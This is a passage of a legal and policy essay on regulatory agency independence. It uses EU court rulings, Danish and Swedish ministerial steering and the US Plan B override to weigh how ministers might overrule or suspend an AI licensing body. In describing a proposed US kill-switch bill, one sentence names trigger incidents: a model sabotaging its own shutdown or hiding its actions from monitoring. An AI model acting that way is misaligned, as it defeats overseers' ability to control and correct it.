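Germany's state governments supervised the authorities that monitored private companies' use of personal data. The governments could influence the authorities' decisions and in some cases cancel and replace them. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that the supervision merely made sure the authorities followed the law. The Court of Justice ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany* (2010).

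The Court accepted that Germany only wanted to ensure legality, and it did not look for evidence of abuse. The risk of political influence was enough, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to what its supervisors would accept. The judges also observed that a government can have its own interests, such as obtaining a company's data for tax or police work, or favouring companies that are important to the regional economy. Ericsson and Cementa were similarly important to Sweden.

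Austria lost a similar case in 2012, partly because its chancellor had an unconditional right to be informed about all aspects of the authority's work. The Swedish practice of informal contacts assumes that sharing information is harmless as long as nobody expresses a wish, but the Austrian ruling treated the chancellor's right to information as a threat to the authority's independence.

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri data protection commissioner for a six-year term in 2008, and he investigated the government's handling of data. In 2011 the government proposed, and parliament passed, a law that abolished his office at the end of the year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA*. The law in force until then allowed early removal only on a few grounds, such as long incapacity, a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest,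 as SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors* explains.

The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). A state may reorganise its authority, but it must let the head serve out the term or follow the existing removal rules. Otherwise the threat of removal could make the head obey in advance. Peers (2014) adds that a government could press private employers not to hire a supervisor it had removed, and that employers might avoid hiring them without being asked.

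The Court applied a similarly strict view to energy regulators in September 2021, in case C-718/18. German law let the federal government decide by ordinance how the regulator set network charges and conditions for grid access. EU directives gave those choices to the regulator and barred it from taking instructions on them. Germany argued that elected politicians had to set the main rules for such a powerful agency. It lost because the government had used general rules to settle questions that EU law left to the regulator, which was a breach even without ministers interfering in individual cases.

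### How far the EU standard goes beyond the Swedish ban

| Form of influence | Swedish ban | Complete independence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction about one case | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| General instruction on how to carry out the authority's own tasks | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Government cancels the authority's decision | Allowed if an act sends appeals to the government | Forbidden |
| Early removal of the head | Not covered | Forbidden unless the removal follows rules already in place |
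| Indirect influence | Forbidden if someone tries to sway a particular case | Forbidden if it creates a risk of political influence on decisions |

The two standards differ most over general instructions. If an EU law modelled on the energy directives let the licensing body set the capability threshold, the Swedish government could no longer raise that threshold by ordinance. Parliament could still define the body's powers, help appoint its management and require reports.

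Sweden's arrangements for removing agency heads are less exposed to legal challenge than they might seem. Like Jóri, Ann-Marie Begler left her post, at the Social Insurance Agency, years early. But Sweden had a rule that allowed transfers, and a government that followed it properly might satisfy the Court. A rule that lets ministers move a head because they have lost confidence in that person would still be hard to reconcile with the Court's concern that heads who fear removal will obey ministers in advance.

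Article 70 also requires member states to give their AI authorities enough funding and enough staff who understand the technology in depth. Halving an authority's testing staff, which the Swedish ban allows, could therefore breach EU law if it left the authority unable to do its work.

It is uncertain how much of the stricter standard applies to Sweden's AI authorities. In the German data case, the Court wrote that independence normally means that a public body can act "completely freely", without instructions or pressure. On that reading, the Swedish government could not tell PTS how to interpret the AI Act, even in general terms. But Article 70 does not use the word "complete" or expressly ban instructions, whereas the same Act expressly forbids the scientific panel to take them. This difference makes a looser standard for PTS somewhat more likely, though relying on it would be risky for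 the government.

The Act is stricter for policing, migration, courts and elections, where a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Sweden chose its data protection authority, IMY. For this work, EU law overrides the agency's ordinary duty to obey the government's general directives.

The Commission's AI Office would not meet the standard of independence that the Commission argued for in its cases against Germany and Hungary. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS 2010) summarised the German ruling as requiring that an authority not be part of government, because the government may itself be an interested party. The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, which also negotiates trade agreements and runs industrial policy.

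### The case for a political executive

Germany argued on principle that an authority that can intervene against citizens and companies should follow a government that answers to parliament, because otherwise voters cannot correct it. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* makes a related point about judges. They must be free from pressure, but someone, probably the state, has to step in if a judge sleeps through the closing arguments.

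The Court replied that parliament can still legislate and demand reports, that parliament or the government can appoint the authority's management, and that courts can correct an authority that breaks the law. This is a good answer for an authority that exceeds its powers, but a weaker one for an authority that acts lawfully but shows poor judgement, for instance by waiting too long to act against a dangerous model.

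The democratic argument is also stronger for frontier models than for personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, but it has no such rule for AI safety. Recalling a model could disrupt hospitals in 27 countries and bring retaliation from the United States, and the head of a technical agency has neither the mandate nor the means to deal with that. The Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements, may be better able to resist US pressure. The EU courts limit how much discretion the Commission may delegate to a separate agency, so an independent EU regulator might have narrower powers than the Commission.

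The democratic argument assumes that the executive answers to a parliament. Sweden's parliament can remove a single minister, but the European Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, and needs two thirds of the votes cast, representing a majority of its members. It seems very unlikely to do so over one model. The Commission therefore makes political decisions with much less accountability than the argument requires.

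The Commission could keep the power to recall models but publish the evaluators' findings, with dangerous details removed, before the commissioners vote. Members of the European Parliament would then know when commissioners had overridden a safety assessment, and could ask whether trade was the reason.

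## Denmark and the Plan B decision: ministers who may overrule an agency

A Danish minister can openly overrule most agencies in a single case, as Wenander (2016) explains in *Rättsliga ramar för styrning av förvaltningen i Danmark och Sverige*, a comparison of Danish and Swedish law. In December 2011 an American cabinet member openly overruled an agency over the medicine Plan B, and a court later examined her reasons in detail.

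### The case for letting a minister decide

Swedish drafters left some environmental decisions to the government because it answers to voters, and the same argument applies to frontier models. Ministers may have to weigh a risk of war or a large economic loss, and testing can't settle that judgment. They also have information that a licensing body does not. The body's tests might show that a model can help someone attack a power grid, but perhaps only the intelligence services know that a hostile state is planning such an attack next month.

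The most practical argument for giving ministers a legal power to overrule the licensing body is that it might at least put their influence on record. Ministers will want to influence decisions this important even if the constitution forbids it, and if they are not allowed to do so in writing, some will do it by telephone.

### How Danish ministers direct agencies

A Danish minister heads a ministry alone and in principle can decide everything in its field, including individual cases, though officials decide nearly all of those cases on the minister's behalf. The minister can give orders to the agencies under the ministry and take over a case from them. The prime minister cannot legally order another minister to act in a particular way.

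Ministers can be tried for how they use this power. In 1995 the Danish court of impeachment convicted a former justice minister because the ministry had breached the Aliens Act by leaving Tamil refugees' family reunification cases undecided when they were ready for a decision. Officials had warned the minister that this could not go on, which mattered in the case. Danish officials must give advice that is lawful, truthful, professionally sound and neutral between political parties. But they may refuse an order only if it is clearly unlawful, so a specialist who merely thought that a minister had misread a test result would have to comply.

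In Sweden, the agency can end up with the blame. According to Wenander, a 2007 government inquiry reasoned that an agency head who has doubts about informal steering can either follow it and take full responsibility or ask the government for a formal decision. The ban forbids the government to make such a decision on a pending application, so the head of a licensing body who followed informal steering would bear sole responsibility for the result.

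Danish law also keeps ministers out of some cases. The tax minister may not decide anyone's tax, and special rules apply to prosecutions. If parliament sets up an independent board by statute, the ministry has limited power to give it orders or take over its cases. The limits depend on the statute's purpose and design. Denmark could give an AI licensing board roughly the protection that Article 2 gives a Swedish agency, but a later majority could remove that protection with an ordinary act. Denmark has long been moving appeals from ministers to appeal boards so that ministries can concentrate on general and political questions.

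Danish ministers seem to take over cases rarely, but they may still influence them. Political scientists have pointed out that the possibility of a minister taking over a case can lead officials to decide it as they think the minister would. This leaves no order for a court or parliament to examine. Finding out what happened can also be slow. One Danish commission examined allegations that the tax ministry had unlawfully interfered in a tax case about the opposition leader's husband, and another examined how officials had handled citizenship applications from stateless people. Each worked for several years and held about 40 witness hearings.

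Denmark is therefore only weak evidence that a legal power to overrule an agency brings ministerial pressure into the open. The tax affair can even support the opposite conclusion, because the law gave the minister no open way to intervene in it.

Wenander finds the two countries closer in practice than their constitutions suggest, because Sweden makes up for its ban through informal contacts like those in the Huawei case. But Danish critics usually complain that ministers have gone further than the law allows, while Swedish inquiries have repeatedly concluded that governments steer their agencies too little. Wenander compares legal rules and does not measure influence, so the comparison cannot show how often a Swedish minister gets the result a Danish one would have ordered.

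### The Plan B decision

Plan B One-Step is a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy if a woman takes it within three days of unprotected sex. In 2011 American pharmacies required a prescription for it only from girls under 17. The manufacturer, Teva, applied that February to remove the age limit.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, wanted to approve the application. Its specialists, who included gynaecologists and paediatricians, found the pill safe and effective for adolescents. The data also showed that girls understood it was not for routine use and could take it properly without help from a doctor or nurse. Margaret Hamburg, the agency's commissioner, wrote in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (2011) that she had reviewed the evidence and agreed. But on the morning of 7 December, Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary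 of health and human services, sent her a memo directing her to refuse the application, and Hamburg did so the same day.

In *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary*, Sebelius accepted that the pill was safe and effective when used appropriately. She objected that Teva's studies of whether buyers understood the label and used the pill correctly did not cover all ages. About 10 per cent of girls can bear children by the age of 11.1, and she thought it common knowledge that girls that young think and behave differently from older teenagers. She claimed authority to decide because the law made her responsible for carrying out the medicines act through the FDA's commissioner. President Obama backed her the next day and spoke of 10- and 11-year-olds buying the pill "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

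On 5 April 2013 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, ordered the government to make this type of contraceptive available without a prescription or an age limit. In his *Memorandum & Order*, he went through Sebelius's memo sentence by sentence. The gap in the data was real, but the FDA had told Teva that its studies did not need a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13. Fewer than 200,000 American 11-year-olds could become pregnant, and fewer than 3 per cent of girls under 13 were sexually active. The FDA also normally relied on labels to protect young people. For instance, it had approved a diet pill for adults only, although teenagers could buy it in shops.

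Sebelius had not questioned the evidence about girls aged 13 to 16, but she never explained why they should need a prescription. When Korman asked about these girls, the government's lawyer replied that the FDA's commissioner could not answer because Sebelius had made the decision.

The ruling rested on a rule that an agency may not depart from its settled policies without a rational explanation. Korman also called Sebelius's motive "obviously political", since a presidential election was less than a year away and many health experts thought she wanted to avoid angering religious groups. This part of the ruling is weaker because Korman had no evidence from Sebelius about her motives and inferred them from the circumstances and from how poor her reasons were.

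The secretary's legal authority was also less clear than the outcome suggests. Korman thought Congress had entrusted such decisions primarily to the FDA, but RAPS, an association for medical regulation professionals, reported that Hamburg herself told an interviewer Congress had given the actual authority to the secretary. On 20 June 2013, the FDA approved Teva's application on the terms it had wanted to accept 18 months earlier (RAPS, 2013).

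### What the written order made possible

The FDA also came under hidden pressure over Plan B. Women's health groups sued the agency in January 2005 for refusing to let an earlier version of the pill be sold freely. About four years later, in 2009, Korman found that the Bush White House had influenced the agency through the commissioner's office. He sent the question back to the FDA, which took almost three more years.

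In 2011 the public knew within a day who had made the decision, why she had made it, and that the specialists disagreed. The plaintiffs moved to add Sebelius as a defendant two months later, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*, and they won 16 months after her memo. Because of this openness, nobody had to prove this time that a politician had intervened. That doesn't explain all of the difference between the two cases, because Korman already knew the medicine and could use evidence from the earlier one.

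The written order also let Hamburg disagree in public. An official who gives in to a telephone call usually has to defend the result as her own, and the FDA did something similar in a related case. Five days after Sebelius's order, it rejected the women's groups' petition to remove the age limit for all contraceptives of this type, and presented the rejection as its own review's conclusion. Korman (2013) called this effort "fanciful" when he refused in May to suspend his ruling. Sebelius had given no order on the petition, but her published order about one product had in practice decided it.

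The override had no expiry date, and making it public did little to shorten it. The November 2012 election did not correct it either. Obama won with the age limit still in force, and few voters can have based their choice of president on it.

Korman could test Sebelius's reasons against the FDA's consistent policies and its decisions on many other medicines. A new AI licensing body would have very few precedents, so it would need to publish its test methods and reasons from its first case. Otherwise, a court would have little to judge a minister's reasons against.

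### Overruling an AI licensing body

Sebelius read the FDA's summary of the evidence and reached a different conclusion without any secret information. According to SCOTUSblog, Korman wrote that she "lacks any medical or scientific expertise", and few ministers would know more about testing AI models. Plan B is therefore good evidence against letting ministers reinterpret the specialists' data. It is much weaker evidence against letting a minister overrule the agency when the minister accepts the test results but knows from intelligence who is about to misuse the model.

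A licensing body with security-cleared staff could receive most of that intelligence itself. But a foreign partner will sometimes forbid the government to pass it on, and then ministers may be the only people who can act on it. The licensing law could let them overrule the body on such grounds while requiring them to accept its technical findings.

Specialists have no mandate to weigh war or economic loss, but ministers have interests of their own. They may want a developer's investment before an election, or a model that the armed forces have already ordered. Specialists have conflicts too. A tester may hope to work for the developer, and a body that has approved a model may be slow to admit a mistake. Specialists' conflicts are a reason to let ministers stop a release that the body has approved, but not to let them force one that it has refused.

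Forcing a release would also weaken the licensing system. A developer works hardest on safeguards when it believes that an unsafe model will stay off the market. If the government could release the model anyway, the developer could put that effort into persuading ministers instead, and other countries would have less reason to trust a Swedish approval. Ministers could also no longer say that the government cannot intervene, as Ericsson's chief executive was told in the Huawei case.

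The best case for a power to force a release is probably a cyberattack already under way, when the only model that can find the flaws the attackers are using is still waiting for approval. Only a few defenders at power companies and agencies would need the model, so the licensing body could have a fast procedure for approving it for named users. That would meet the need without letting ministers overrule a refusal.

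A power that can only stop releases can still do harm, as the Plan B decision shows. Sebelius stopped the removal of an age limit, so a rule that lets ministers block releases but never approve them would have allowed her decision. Girls under 17 still had to find a doctor in time, and older women had to prove their age at a pharmacy counter. Blocking an AI model could similarly keep a useful diagnostic tool from hospitals, and competitors would have reason to lobby for a block.

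### Two American bills

On 23 July, six weeks after the export order against Anthropic, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet member stop models. The United States has no licensing body, so neither bill would let anyone overrule an approval, but they show how a statute might grant such a power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the group behind one bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the other, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

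| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| What must be true | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has already happened |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, with renewals | None |
| Publication | Final orders and renewals | Not required |
| Report to Congress | Within three days | Required, with no deadline |
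| Ordinary court review | Only after a final order | On a petition within 60 days |

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the much more careful of the two. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The secretary must set out the facts and reasons for a final order in writing. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

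The bill's weak point is the provisional order. The secretary can issue one before making the full finding and need not publish it, and courts can hear only constitutional claims against it until a final order follows. The controls that kept Fable 5 offline lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a secretary could impose a similar stop and lift it before any ordinary court challenge became possible. Congress would know about the order within three days, but the public might not.

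The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary, and the section on emergency orders does not require anyone to publish the under secretary's opinion. Sebelius's order was easy to challenge in large part because Hamburg disagreed publicly, and this bill does not ensure that an under secretary's disagreement would be made public.

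The bill tries to close other routes by barring anyone in the federal government, "including the President", from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and by letting a developer sue over any attempt to do so. But an official could give a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service will obtain the model, which was one of the grounds for the order against Anthropic. The developer would then have to prove the real reason, which openness was supposed to make unnecessary.

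The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) can be used only after something has gone wrong outside a test, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of economic damage. This makes the Act harder to use against a model that someone merely dislikes, but it would probably not help when researchers report that a model's safeguards have failed and nobody has yet exploited the failure. An order from the secretary continues indefinitely unless the secretary or a court ends it. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request is denied if the secretary does not answer within five days.

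The Center for American Progress considers both bills early attempts. It wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever legal power an administration uses, which would deal with the gap in the FRONTIER Act. It also suggests that Congress itself might be able to override a restriction.

### A limited override under the Swedish ban

Sweden could not simply copy Denmark. Wenander finds it hard to see how Swedish law would allow a new agency that the government or a single minister directed in individual cases. Sweden also could not copy Sebelius's method of ordering the agency's head to refuse the application, because Article 2 forbids such orders and no ordinary act of parliament could permit them.

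The ban could coexist with a government power to suspend a release. The licensing body would make its own decision, and the act would let the government then suspend the release by a separate decision, much as it already makes the decisions that parliament has reserved for the cabinet. The body's approval and published reasons would stand. The government would have to issue the suspension in its own name, so nobody could present it as the body's view.

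The 72-hour emergency suspension proposed earlier is for cases where the licensing body has not yet ruled. Ministers need somewhat longer to stop a model that specialists have already examined and approved, because they may have to wait for intelligence or talk to allies, but they should also face stricter conditions. The act could allow a 30-day suspension, renewable once if there are new facts. After that, the government would have to convince the body to withdraw its approval or let the release go ahead. Under this limit, Sebelius could have delayed the change to Plan B by two months at most.

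The act should list the permitted grounds for overruling the body, such as defence, foreign policy and intelligence about a planned attack, and exclude disagreement with the test results. The government should publish its reasons on the day it decides, alongside the body's assessment, and give any secret part to the court and the Committee on the Constitution. A suspended developer has a strong reason to appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court, so review would work reasonably well if the act gave the court a short deadline. Review would do little against a forced release, because the developer would not challenge it, which is another reason to let the government stop releases but not force them.

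The American proposal's legislative vote to lift a single model's suspension would not work in Sweden, because parliament must stay out of individual administrative cases. Parliament could still change the government's power in future cases or remove the responsible minister.

The override could still weaken the ban in practice if the licensing body, like Danish officials, adapted its decisions to what it expected ministers to do. It might refuse a model it considered safe because it thought the government would stop the release anyway. The refusal would look like a technical judgement, and ministers would never have to give their reasons. To reduce this risk, the act could allow the government to use its power only after the body had published its decision. A ministry that hinted at a suspension while the application was pending would then be trying to influence the case, which most lawyers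 would call a breach of Article 2.
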